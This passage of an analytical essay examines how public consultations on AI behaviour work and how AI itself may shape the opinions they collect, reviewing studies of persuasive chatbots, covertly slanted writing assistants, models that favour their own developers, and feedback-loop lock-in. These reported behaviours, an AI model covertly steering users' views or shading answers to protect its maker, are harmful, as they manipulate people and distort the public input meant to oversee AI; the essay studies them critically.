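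The student in this example has not come to love the app. Unlike Elster's fox, she still wants what she cannot have. The app has changed her options by making it hard to go without it. A government that holds the present-opinion view would not need to discount any opinions to hear her objection. It would only have to ask her what she wants for everyone, instead of counting how often she logs in.

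A student's answer about a campus without Instagram could still change, because she is guessing what it would be like, as Cincinnati's voters were about speed governors. She might miss the app more than she expected, or people might make other arrangements within a week. A university could find out by organising a term without the app and then asking its students again.

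## How the public is asked what AI should do

Companies, governments and researchers have several ways to find out how people want AI to behave. All are forms of value elicitation, which means asking people for their values to set rules or to train or instruct an AI system. Sometimes the answers are used directly to train or instruct a model, and sometimes they only go into a non-binding report.

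### Picking the better of two answers

In the most widely used procedure, which also requires the least from participants, a developer pays people to read two answers from a chatbot and pick the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. The developer also recruits the raters and writes their instructions. When OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it asked raters to consider whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, but training reduced their judgements to a single score for each answer.

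The people who rate chatbot responses probably influence chatbots more than participants in any public consultation do, because their choices train the model directly. Yet they are often crowdworkers, technology workers or students, and nobody picked them to represent the public.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, show how much such ratings leave out. They analysed how 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers described, in their own words, the way an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted claims backed by experts, some wanted every side of an argument, and some wanted to be told things even if they were unpopular. Fifteen per cent mentioned whether AI should seem human, and of these, 57 per cent wanted it to and 33 per cent did not. A reward model trained on everyone's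 combined choices will tend to give both groups what the larger one likes. It also cannot record a conditional request, such as that AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked".

People do not always choose what they say they want. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the participants' conversations with chatbots and found 12 answers that made factual claims, 9 of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had preferred the answer with the most errors.

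Open questions have their own weaknesses. This one gave professional help and storytelling as examples of different settings, and many people then brought up those two. Two researchers who separately sorted the answers into categories agreed only moderately. Still, 18 per cent of participants volunteered that they did not want AI to be biased or to influence people's opinions.

### A constitution written by vote

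Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to let members of the public write one. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process.

The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They turned away people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers started the vote with 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. They thought the 21 starting statements made little difference to the outcome, since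 participants submitted many more.

Participants contributed 1,127 statements, but only 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant suggestions. They also removed some requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". This filtering was reasonable for training a model, but it removed evidence of what people wanted.

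Polis then sorted the participants into two groups according to how they had voted. The researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed with it:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees).

The researchers kept statements that scored at least 0.723. They chose that cutoff only because it gave the public constitution 95 separate ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own constitution.

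### How a shared influence passes as consensus

Suppose 700 people are in group A and 300 are in group B, and they vote on two invented statements.

| Statement | Group A agrees (%) | Group B agrees (%) | Everyone (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers should be easy to understand | 90 | 85 | 88.5 | 0.765 |
| The AI should refuse to discuss weapons | 95 | 40 | 78.5 | 0.38 |

The first statement enters the constitution, but the second is left out because most of group B does not support it, even though more than three quarters of all participants do. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the procedure as a kind of majority rule, but with two groups it is much stricter, because a statement equally popular in both needs about 85 per cent support in each.

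A third statement might be that AI should never take sides on a moral question. Before chatbots became common, 80 per cent of group A and 50 per cent of group B would have agreed, for a score of 0.40. Both groups then spend a year using chatbots that decline to take sides. Agreement rises to 90 per cent in group A and 85 per cent in group B, the score rises to 0.765, and the statement enters the constitution. If the chatbots had influenced only group A, raising its agreement to 95 per cent, the score would have been 0.475 and the statement would have failed.

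The rule therefore blocks an influence only if it reaches just one group. It cannot distinguish a view the two groups arrived at separately from one they absorbed from the same source. Sorting people by their votes does not help, because a view everyone has absorbed does not divide them. Surveys about cars have a similar problem, since people who do not rely on cars seem to make the same allowances for cars as people who do.

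The real vote produced a lot of agreement. For the median statement, the shares who agreed and disagreed were 75 percentage points apart. Americans may want similar things from a chatbot, or they may have learned what to expect from the same few products and news stories. The votes are compatible with either explanation. Telling them apart would require a record of earlier opinion or a comparison with people who had little exposure to AI, but the researchers had screened out the people with the least exposure.

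### What the public constitution changed

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using the public constitution and the other using Anthropic's. About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's, but the public one emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did about as well as the other model at language and mathematics. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. The researchers could not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution.

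Both were research models. Anthropic decided which of the public's ideas to use, and when it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on disability rights from this work.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), the company surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 chatbot requests, which OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. Participants ranked four possible replies to each request and explained their choices, without reading the Spec itself. AI wrote all four replies, three of them to represent different opinions about how to answer.

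OpenAI then had a version of GPT-5 rank the same replies according to the Spec, and its rankings agreed with people's about 80 per cent of the time. The figure probably overstates support for the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced how the model interpreted the document, so the model might agree with people even where the Spec gave little guidance.

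OpenAI used the disagreements to draft changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, proposed new wording, and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that people wanted the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method had missed. OpenAI's staff then decided what to adopt, and nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected their views.

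According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad audience. Survey participants also favoured letting the models tailor political content more closely, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults, which participants had supported too. The refusal shows that the survey was advisory, though it is easy to defend, since people who judge one reply at a time have no reason to think about millions of tailored messages.

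OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in such methods. In January 2026 it published a successor, which Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, built from the same group of participants. For each request, people rated six ready-made criteria for a good reply from −10 to 10 and could add their own. A criterion's weight in the full dataset is

average rating × ⁴√(number of people who rated it).

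If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 5, its weight is 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one person wrote and rated 10 has the same weight. Participants did not see the criteria that others added, so an unusual idea could count heavily even though nobody else had a chance to reject it.

A shorter version keeps up to four compatible criteria for each request, after a language model and human reviewers have merged similar ones. One request came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women for leadership roles without getting sued. The full list of criteria included both a clear moral objection to discrimination and a neutral, non-judgemental tone. The shorter list omitted both, but included warning about legal risks and challenging stereotypes. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants. In a follow-up with 982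 people, participants preferred the higher-scoring reply a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. OpenAI presents the scores as a way to examine models and disagreements, but does not promise to train models on them.

### Discussion with software in the middle

Polls usually record what people think on the spot. Deliberative polling surveys a representative sample, gives participants information, lets them discuss the subject in small groups, and surveys them again. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab used this method for a Community Forum on generative AI with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The organisers wrote the proposals that participants rated, and an automated moderator managed the online discussions. According to Stanford's report, most participants in each country accepted human-like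 chatbots as long as users were told. Meta was free to decide what to do with the results.

The Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, which began in 2024, reach more countries and let people answer in their own words. The organisers choose the questions and use Remesh, a platform on which participants write opinions and vote on one another's. Nobody can vote on everything, so Remesh predicts the missing votes. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) reports that these predictions are 75 to 80 per cent accurate. In the version the paper describes, the platform picks out statements with support across demographic groups, a language model condenses them, experts review the result, and participants vote again. The Collective Intelligence Project publishes its findings but has no model of its own to train.

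Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, gives AI a larger part. Its developers tested it on political and social questions with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. The process has five steps:

1. Each member of a group privately writes an opinion on a question that the researchers have set.
2. A language model drafts statements that the group might accept.
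3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule that compares drafts in pairs picks the best four.
4. The members rank those four, and the same rule selects a winner.
5. They criticise the winner, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a follow-up by the developers, calls the third step a simulated election. That step eliminates most of the drafts before any human sees them.

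In the original study, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), participants preferred statements written by an AI to those written by human mediators, and often moved towards a shared view. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that just over 56 per cent preferred the AI's statements. It also reports the scholar Volpe's objection that Habermas never thought discussion should aim at consensus. A system that searches for statements everyone will accept may steer a group away from a disagreement worth having. The experiment produced statements for the groups and did not change any law or AI model.

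*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a discussion when AI facilitated it, particularly if they were sceptical of AI. If sceptics stay away, an AI-run consultation about AI will overstate support for it, even if the software treats all participants fairly.

*Habermolt* (2026) argues that AI mediators save effort for organisers but not for participants, who must keep reading, writing and returning to the discussion. It proposes reducing participants' effort by having AI representatives deliberate on their behalf.

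### Polls about regulation

Governments also commission ordinary surveys. The British government runs a regular one on attitudes to data and AI. It includes telephone interviews with some people who have little digital experience, so it covers some of the people excluded from the constitution vote. Such polls have no fixed effect on the law, but ministers can cite them.

In a December 2025 poll on AI regulation, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) questioned 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They showed each person pairs of invented proposals and asked which was better. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The researchers combined these features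 at random so they could estimate the effect of each. People chose proposals that put safety first about 56 per cent of the time and those that put innovation first about 44 per cent. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. In China, the preference for safety could have been due to chance.

Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that regulation does not match what citizens want, especially in the United States. But they found that people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable cared more about safety. They also expect preferences to be "endogenous to AI development itself", changing as people encounter its effects. If so, a government could close the gap by changing its rules or by waiting for people to get used to AI.

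In *What Do We Want From AI?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), John Nelson suggests asking people about their public values, which he argues change slowly, while opinions about a new technology can change quickly. Free speech and physical safety, two such values, were each supported by over 90 per cent of respondents in one survey of more than 2,000 Americans. However, Nelson says that people who share a value disagree about how to apply it. Values can also change over time, as they did when Americans came to see streets as places for cars.

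### Where AI can enter

AI can affect these procedures at five points:

- Participants may have used AI before anyone asks them about it, and may take its current behaviour as normal.
- AI can write the options, as it did in OpenAI's survey. People can rank four replies without ever seeing the one they would have wanted.
- AI can interview people or mediate between them. Revel and Pénigaud propose a system that would ask people to reconsider their opinions and offer them other perspectives, but they worry that it might meddle with people's thinking or that people might rely on it too much.
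- AI can summarise what people wrote, and a minority view may disappear when a model merges similar answers.
- AI can supply the answers, by predicting votes or by deliberating for people. Participants may also paste a chatbot's text into an open question.

One company's models can be used at several of these points. In OpenAI's survey, AI wrote the replies, interpreted the Spec and drafted some of the changes. If the models share a bias, a later step may not correct the bias introduced by an earlier one. A participant who uses ChatGPT at home may bring the same bias to the survey.

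### What the procedures take for granted

All these procedures treat people's answers as information about something that existed before the question. Revel and Pénigaud doubt that a collective will exists independently of how organisers ask about it. People may vote differently in public and in secret, for example, and neither vote is obviously the real one. The counting rule matters as well. In one of their examples, seven people rank three options:

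- four prefer A, then B, then C;
- two prefer B, then C, then A;
- one prefers C, then B, then A.

Option A wins if each person votes only for a favourite, but option B wins by 9 points to 8 if a first place earns two points and a second place earns one. Revel and Pénigaud conclude that the results should guide public debate without binding anyone. That advice suits a town discussing its future better than a developer, who has to train the model to behave in a particular way.

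Organisers also decide what is open for discussion. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, reviewed ten public participation projects that OpenAI funded in 2023. They found that the projects shared several largely unspoken assumptions, and recommended looking for other kinds of participation outside the technology industry. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that the public should first decide whether to use AI for a given purpose at all. Anthropic and OpenAI asked the public only how a chatbot should behave. Cuéllar and Huq worried about this power to set the question, because people can answer freely and still have no say in what they are asked.

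Bachmann and colleagues also criticise the way developers combine answers. Preference ratings settle disagreements between raters without anyone deciding how, and the constitution vote came with no formal guarantee of fairness. They propose applying social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting, and describe an AI system as a function

*f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*,

where *X* is a user's request, *P*₁ to *P*ₙ are the stated preferences of *n* people or organisations with a stake in the answer, and *Y* is the answer. Researchers can then test the system against explicit standards. Under the participation standard, nobody should get a worse result by stating a preference than by staying silent. Under unanimity, if everyone prefers one available answer to another, the system should not give the other. Researchers could count how often a system breaks each standard.

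These tests could expose a system that ignores the public, but not one that has changed what the public wants. Suppose ten people all want a chatbot to give its own opinion on moral questions. It could do so but never does, so it fails the unanimity test. After a year of using it, all ten have come to prefer that it withhold its opinion. The chatbot now passes the test without having changed its behaviour. Bachmann and colleagues allow preferences to vary over time, but their model doesn't represent how the answers, *Y*, affect the preferences people state later.

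## How far AI already moves the opinions being collected

AI can move political opinions a long way under favourable conditions, but there is much less evidence that ordinary use has changed what people say they want from AI law. To measure that effect directly, researchers would have to give some people a chatbot for a year, keep it from others, and ask both groups how governments should regulate AI. Most have tested something easier, such as whether a chatbot can change someone's mind about a policy in ten minutes.

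### Chatbots that try to persuade

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. 76,977 UK adults rated out of 100 how much they agreed with a political statement, talked to one of 19 AI models for about nine minutes, and rated the statement again. Models told only to be as persuasive as they could moved people 8.3 points further than a control group. When models were told to supply facts and evidence, the effect rose to 10.6 points. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than one point.

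Models that made more factual claims persuaded more people, but they also made more mistakes. An AI fact-checker, which the team tested against professional human fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, it rated 62 per cent of claims as accurate when the model was told to supply facts, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

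Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes a *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues of more than 2,300 Americans before the 2024 election. About six minutes with a chatbot that favoured the other candidate moved Trump and Harris supporters roughly two to four points out of 100 towards that candidate, but few changed how they planned to vote. In Canada and Poland, the shift in opinion was about 10 points. Most people have probably thought less about AI regulation than about the presidential candidates, so their views on it may be easier to move.

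*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, found that AI models moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. The advantage disappeared when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods; whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were wrong.

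The evidence is mixed on whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that a conversation moved people's opinions 41 to 52 per cent further than a short written message from the same model. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

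### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

Researchers paid the people in those experiments to discuss politics, but people usually open a chatbot for help with something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion under more ordinary conditions. They built a chatbot and paid registered voters in three American states to use it for four weeks, then randomly divided 3,160 of those voters into groups for eight more weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

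Eight weeks of covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month, the covert arguments moved support by about 1 percentage point, which could easily have been due to chance, and the open conversation moved it by about 21 points.

The covert arguments failed partly because few people met them. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40 per cent of the group still never saw a mention. The overall effect of a message is roughly

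share of people reached × average effect on those reached.

The instruction raised the share of people who heard the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so those people moved by about 0.07 standard deviations. That is still only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, which involved several minutes of argument rather than a passing remark during a chat about household bills.

By the same arithmetic, chatbots may have a limited effect on national opinion about AI law. If 5 per cent of the public discusses AI regulation with a chatbot this year, and those conversations lower support for regulation by 10 points among them, national support falls by only half a point. To lower it by 5 points, chatbots would have to reach half the public and push everyone they reached in the same direction.

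A company that argued more often would also risk losing customers. People who received the covert arguments rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they trusted it about as much as other users did.

The experiment may overstate how much chatbots normally shift opinions, because participants had to hold at least ten conversations a week, which gave the chatbot more chances to influence them than it would usually have. It may also understate what a company could do, because the researchers only changed the chatbot's instructions. A company could train a model to be more persuasive, and could keep doing so for years.

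### How quickly the effects fade

Velez and colleagues also ran a smaller test on a subject closer to technology policy. They paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable or a balanced account of it. The favourable account improved people's opinion of social media by 0.168 standard deviations, and three weeks later the effect had fallen to 0.101. In other experiments with longer follow-ups, the effects faded more.

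| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, on social media | 3 weeks | 60 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), with GPT-4o | 1 month | 36–42 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) | 5–10 months | 14 |

The subjects and models differed, so these figures do not show a single rate of decline. In the longest follow-up, AI's effect fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. People who tried X's algorithmic feed kept following the accounts it had shown them, but nothing similar sustains a new opinion after a conversation ends. People in these experiments also heard only one side, whereas in a public debate they would probably hear replies.

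AI's influence fades over time, but this does little to protect a consultation in which AI takes part. A chatbot that interviews people and records their answers at the end reaches every participant and measures their opinions when its influence is greatest. In the invented example, a 10-point effect that moved national opinion by half a point would move the consultation's result by the full 10 points. An interviewer that argued for one side would be badly designed, but a writing assistant can influence people without arguing.

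### Writing assistants with a built-in slant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant, based on the older model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to favour one side.

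In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of participants who had written with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The critical assistant moved opinion by a similar amount in the other direction. Participants wrote most of their sentences themselves, accepting no suggestions in 63 per cent of them. Even when the assistant opposed their view, only 30 per cent noticed that its suggestions were one-sided.

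The researchers did not measure participants' opinions before the task, but a newer study did. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 participants wrote about standardised testing. The second measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions moved towards the assistant's side by nearly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, or almost an eighth of the scale, which is similar to the effect of a persuasive conversation.

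New information cannot explain the whole shift. People who read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing shifted less than those who saw the arguments as suggestions while writing. About 30 per cent of participants who had the assistant accepted none of its words, yet their opinions shifted too. People may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had just written, or the suggested arguments may have come to mind more easily. The experiments were not designed to tell these explanations apart, and they measured only short-term effects.

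*Reactive Writers* (2026), a study of how people write with such assistants, suggests another way they could influence opinions. It reports that participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. A writer could therefore agree with every suggestion they accepted and still produce an essay that leaned towards the assistant's side.

Williams-Ceci's team warned some participants in advance that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift in their opinions. However, *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a short general warning helped people who were about to talk to a persuasive chatbot. Perhaps people find it easier to resist a chatbot that argues with them than a tool that helps them finish a sentence.

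The researchers in both co-writing studies built the slant into the assistant, so the results do not show how much ordinary assistants change their users' opinions. An assistant can also misrepresent people without changing their minds. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) examines how AI help alters what readers think a writer believes. An official who reads public comments on a proposed AI law could therefore misjudge opinion even if no commenter's views had changed.

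### Asking AI how AI should behave

One experiment used almost exactly the questions that developers ask in their consultations. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) had 4,088 Americans each talk to one of six well-known models. Three quarters of the participants discussed policy proposals, and the rest discussed travel. Of the 65 proposals, 34 came from Meta's 2023 Community Forum and concerned chatbots, such as whether a chatbot should use a person's past conversations without telling that person. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone.

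Among people who discussed the chatbot proposals, 43.8 per cent said the conversation had changed their views. Their answers moved by an average of 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. This counts movement in either direction, so if half the participants had moved up by 1.3 points and half had moved down by 1.3 points, the average answer would have stayed the same. Some of the movement may come from people answering inconsistently when asked the same question twice.

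Average opinions did, however, tend to move in the same direction as they had when people discussed the proposals with one another in Meta's forum. People who spent a few minutes talking with a chatbot about travel showed no such pattern, so what the chatbot said about the proposals apparently mattered.

Hewitt and colleagues take the resemblance as a sign that the models' influence was broadly beneficial. The resemblance offers some reassurance that the models did not simply push people towards what suited their makers. But the researchers acknowledge that two processes can move opinion in the same direction for different reasons. Their standard also depends on how well Meta's forum worked.

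The study found no significant overall differences between the effects of the six models, each from a different company. Switching between chatbots may therefore not give people competing views, and the chatbots' shared influence could later be mistaken for consensus. The study does not show that this has happened, and opinions became slightly more varied after the conversations.

### Does use make people trust AI or oppose regulation?

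Participants' average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale over the first four weeks of Velez's experiment, before the chatbot argued about basic income. Their trust in AI in general rose less. There was no comparison group without the chatbot, and the analysis covers only people who had used it enough to stay in the study, so it may leave out people who disliked the chatbot and dropped out.

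Trust in AI and caution about its answers can also change separately. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested warnings that appeared during people's chatbot conversations. Afterwards, 27 of 45 participants said they were more careful with chatbot answers, or trusted them less, even without the warnings. Their overall trust in AI chatbots barely changed. The study tested the effect of the warnings, so it provides little evidence about how chatbot use alone affects trust or caution.

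Even people who like AI often want the law to regulate it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that 68 per cent of those who strongly agreed that AI would make life easier called it an opportunity, and 15 per cent a risk. Of those who thought existing regulation was too strict, 73 per cent still supported legal rules specific to AI. These are correlations, so they cannot show what changed anyone's mind. They are consistent with the Annenberg survey, in which most heavy AI users wanted more regulation.

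Other people can push opinion in the opposite direction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed attendees before and after an event at Harvard University about whether AI could threaten human survival. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60 per cent rated the risk higher afterwards and none rated it lower. The group was small and had chosen to attend, but the result shows why AI use and concern about AI can rise together. As AI spreads, people encounter more of its critics as well as more of its products.

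### Robotaxis and the companies behind them

San Francisco's polls on driverless cars come closer to measuring support for a policy, but they are weaker evidence of what changed people's views. GrowSF polled voters in general, so the 23-point rise in support avoids the selection problem in JD Power's comparison between riders and non-riders. But voters may have changed their minds because they rode in the cars, saw them every day, heard news about their safety, or were influenced by promotion from companies and campaigners.

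To separate these causes, researchers could poll a similar city without robotaxis on the same dates, much as Fong and colleagues compared Irish smokers with British ones. If opinion rose equally in both cities, national news or advertising would explain the rise better than the cars on the street. If it rose only in San Francisco, local advertising could still be the cause, so they would also need to compare people who had seen different amounts of it.

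The chatbot experiments deal with this problem by assigning participants to groups at random. Participants in every group see the same advertisements and news, so a difference between the groups should come from the chatbot. The experiments are therefore good evidence about AI systems, but they don't measure the effects of the industry's publicity or of its lobbying, which can stop a law without changing public opinion.

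### What models say about their makers

A chatbot could also promote the company that built it. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models play down bad news about their developers. They collected 206 negative stories about seven AI companies and used 25 differently worded prompts to ask 21 of those companies' models to discuss them. They scored how favourable each answer was to the company in the story.

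Finke and Casper found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI treated their own companies more favourably than other companies. They found no such evidence for models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. On their scale, 0 means no special treatment, and 1 means that a model gave only favourable answers about its own company and only unfavourable ones about the rest. The xAI models scored 0.15. A user would be unlikely to notice a bias of that size in one conversation, because it shows up only when many answers are compared.

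One prompt asked whether a story was a reason to regulate the company more. After reading that OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, a DeepSeek model replied that the allegation was not a valid reason for more regulation. Finke and Casper chose this answer as an especially favourable example, so it is not typical. Their overall scores combine all 25 prompts, so they do not show whether models generally oppose regulating their makers.

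Models do not favour their makers on every subject. *Value Leakage* (2026) had models estimate the chance that language models would lead to artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities) by 2035. Two GPT models gave the same estimate whether or not the question mentioned OpenAI. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a slightly lower estimate when the question mentioned Google.

Finke and Casper leave open whether the companies intended the bias, which could be an accident of training. The intention may not matter to a regulator who discounts opinion from interested parties, since the company benefits either way. But the study measured what the models wrote, not what readers came to think, and few people ask a chatbot about its maker's scandals.

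### Narrower opinions and lock-in

If millions of people consult a few similar models, their opinions could become more alike even if no model persuades anyone much. Evidence of this convergence is better for writing than for beliefs. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports that AI suggestions made people's writing more uniform and more Western, but Hewitt and colleagues found no narrowing in people's beliefs after a conversation.

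Narrowing could become self-reinforcing if developers train new models on what people write and say after using the old ones. Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, built a mathematical model of this loop. They define lock-in as a belief becoming irreversibly entrenched. In the model, people and an AI system try to estimate some unknown quantity. Each has evidence, but each also learns from the other's beliefs. Let *N* be the number of agents, counting the AI as one, let λ₁ be how much people trust the AI, and let λ₂ be how much the AI trusts each person. The critical threshold is

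(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1.

The left-hand side is like the strength of an echo. The AI states a belief, each of the *N* − 1 people adopts some of it, and the AI then learns it back from all of them, so the group treats its own earlier opinion as fresh evidence. If both kinds of trust are 0.1, a group of 90 people and one AI returns an echo 0.9 times as strong as the original. After ten rounds the echo has shrunk to about a third of its original strength, and new evidence can outweigh it. With 110 people the echo is 1.1 times as strong, and after ten rounds it has grown to 2.6 times its original strength.

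In simulations at 0.9, the group's belief moved towards the truth. At 1, it still tended to move that way, but with too much confidence. At 1.1, the group settled on a false belief in all 15 simulations.

A laboratory experiment supports the step in this loop where people absorb an AI system's errors. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased algorithm's answer. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the algorithm disagreed with them and almost never when it agreed. Their own judgements became more biased as a result. People may defer less on moral or political questions, where they have commitments of their own.

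Because Qiu's formula includes the number of people, lock-in seems almost inevitable for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users unless the AI trusts each person less as the group grows. Suppose the AI divides a total trust of 1 equally among everyone. Then λ₂ is 1/(*N* − 1), the size of the group cancels out, and the echo is λ₁, which stays below the threshold unless people trust the AI completely. Lock-in is a danger when the AI counts a million people's answers as a million separate pieces of evidence, even though many of those people got the answer from the AI.

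The model is also about beliefs that can be true or false. If a group settles on the wrong figure for a drug's side effects, later evidence could expose the mistake. But if a group settles on the view that chatbots should never take sides on moral questions, perhaps no measurement could show it was wrong, and the people who might have disagreed will have grown up with chatbots that never took sides.

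## What a value-elicitation scheme can do about influence

People who have grown up with chatbots that never take sides on moral questions cannot tell an interviewer what they would have thought otherwise. The organisers of a consultation can prepare for this by recording public opinion before a product spreads, and can later run experiments to estimate how much it has changed people's views. They can also choose who writes the questions, how people answer them and how long the resulting rules last.

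### Recording opinion early

In June and September 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, researchers surveyed a sample of Norwegian residents about government use of AI. *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024) compares the sample with national surveys from 2021 and 2023. Participants at first rated their own knowledge of AI about as highly as the public had in 2021. By 2023 the public claimed to know more, probably because of the attention ChatGPT had attracted. If a value-elicitation scheme had started with a survey in 2023, AI would already have begun to affect the respondents.

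A baseline is useful only if it includes the questions that rule-makers later need. Before Google Glass, few people would have thought to ask about strangers filming in cafés. Asking about the slow-changing public values discussed in John Nelson's essay for Issues in Science and Technology partly solves this problem, because questions about privacy or access to health care will still make sense in ten years. But organisers also need specific questions, such as whether a chatbot should remember conversations, and some of those will go out of date.

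Surveys that question different people each time show only the net change in opinion. If support for a rule falls from 55 to 50 per cent in a town of 1,000 people, 50 people may have stopped supporting it, or 175 may have stopped while 125 started. A panel survey, which questions the same people each time, can distinguish these cases. It also shows whether people started using a product before or after they changed their minds, which they may not remember if asked later.

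Panels lose members over time, and answering a survey can change what people think. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 forum about chatbots. The forum's control group of 1,108 people completed two surveys but took no part in the discussions. Among Americans in this group, support for letting AI assistants give answers that some people might find offensive still fell by 0.58 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The news, the first survey or chance could explain the fall.

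A panel also cannot separate a product's effect from the effect of whatever led people to start using it. Someone who starts an office job may begin using a chatbot and pick up her colleagues' politics in the same month.

### Changing who uses the product

An organiser could deal with that problem by recruiting people who do not use chatbots, giving a random half of them a free subscription, and asking everyone for their views on AI law a year later. Researchers have used random assignment to study how X's feed and a slanted chatbot affect political opinions, though not opinions about AI law.

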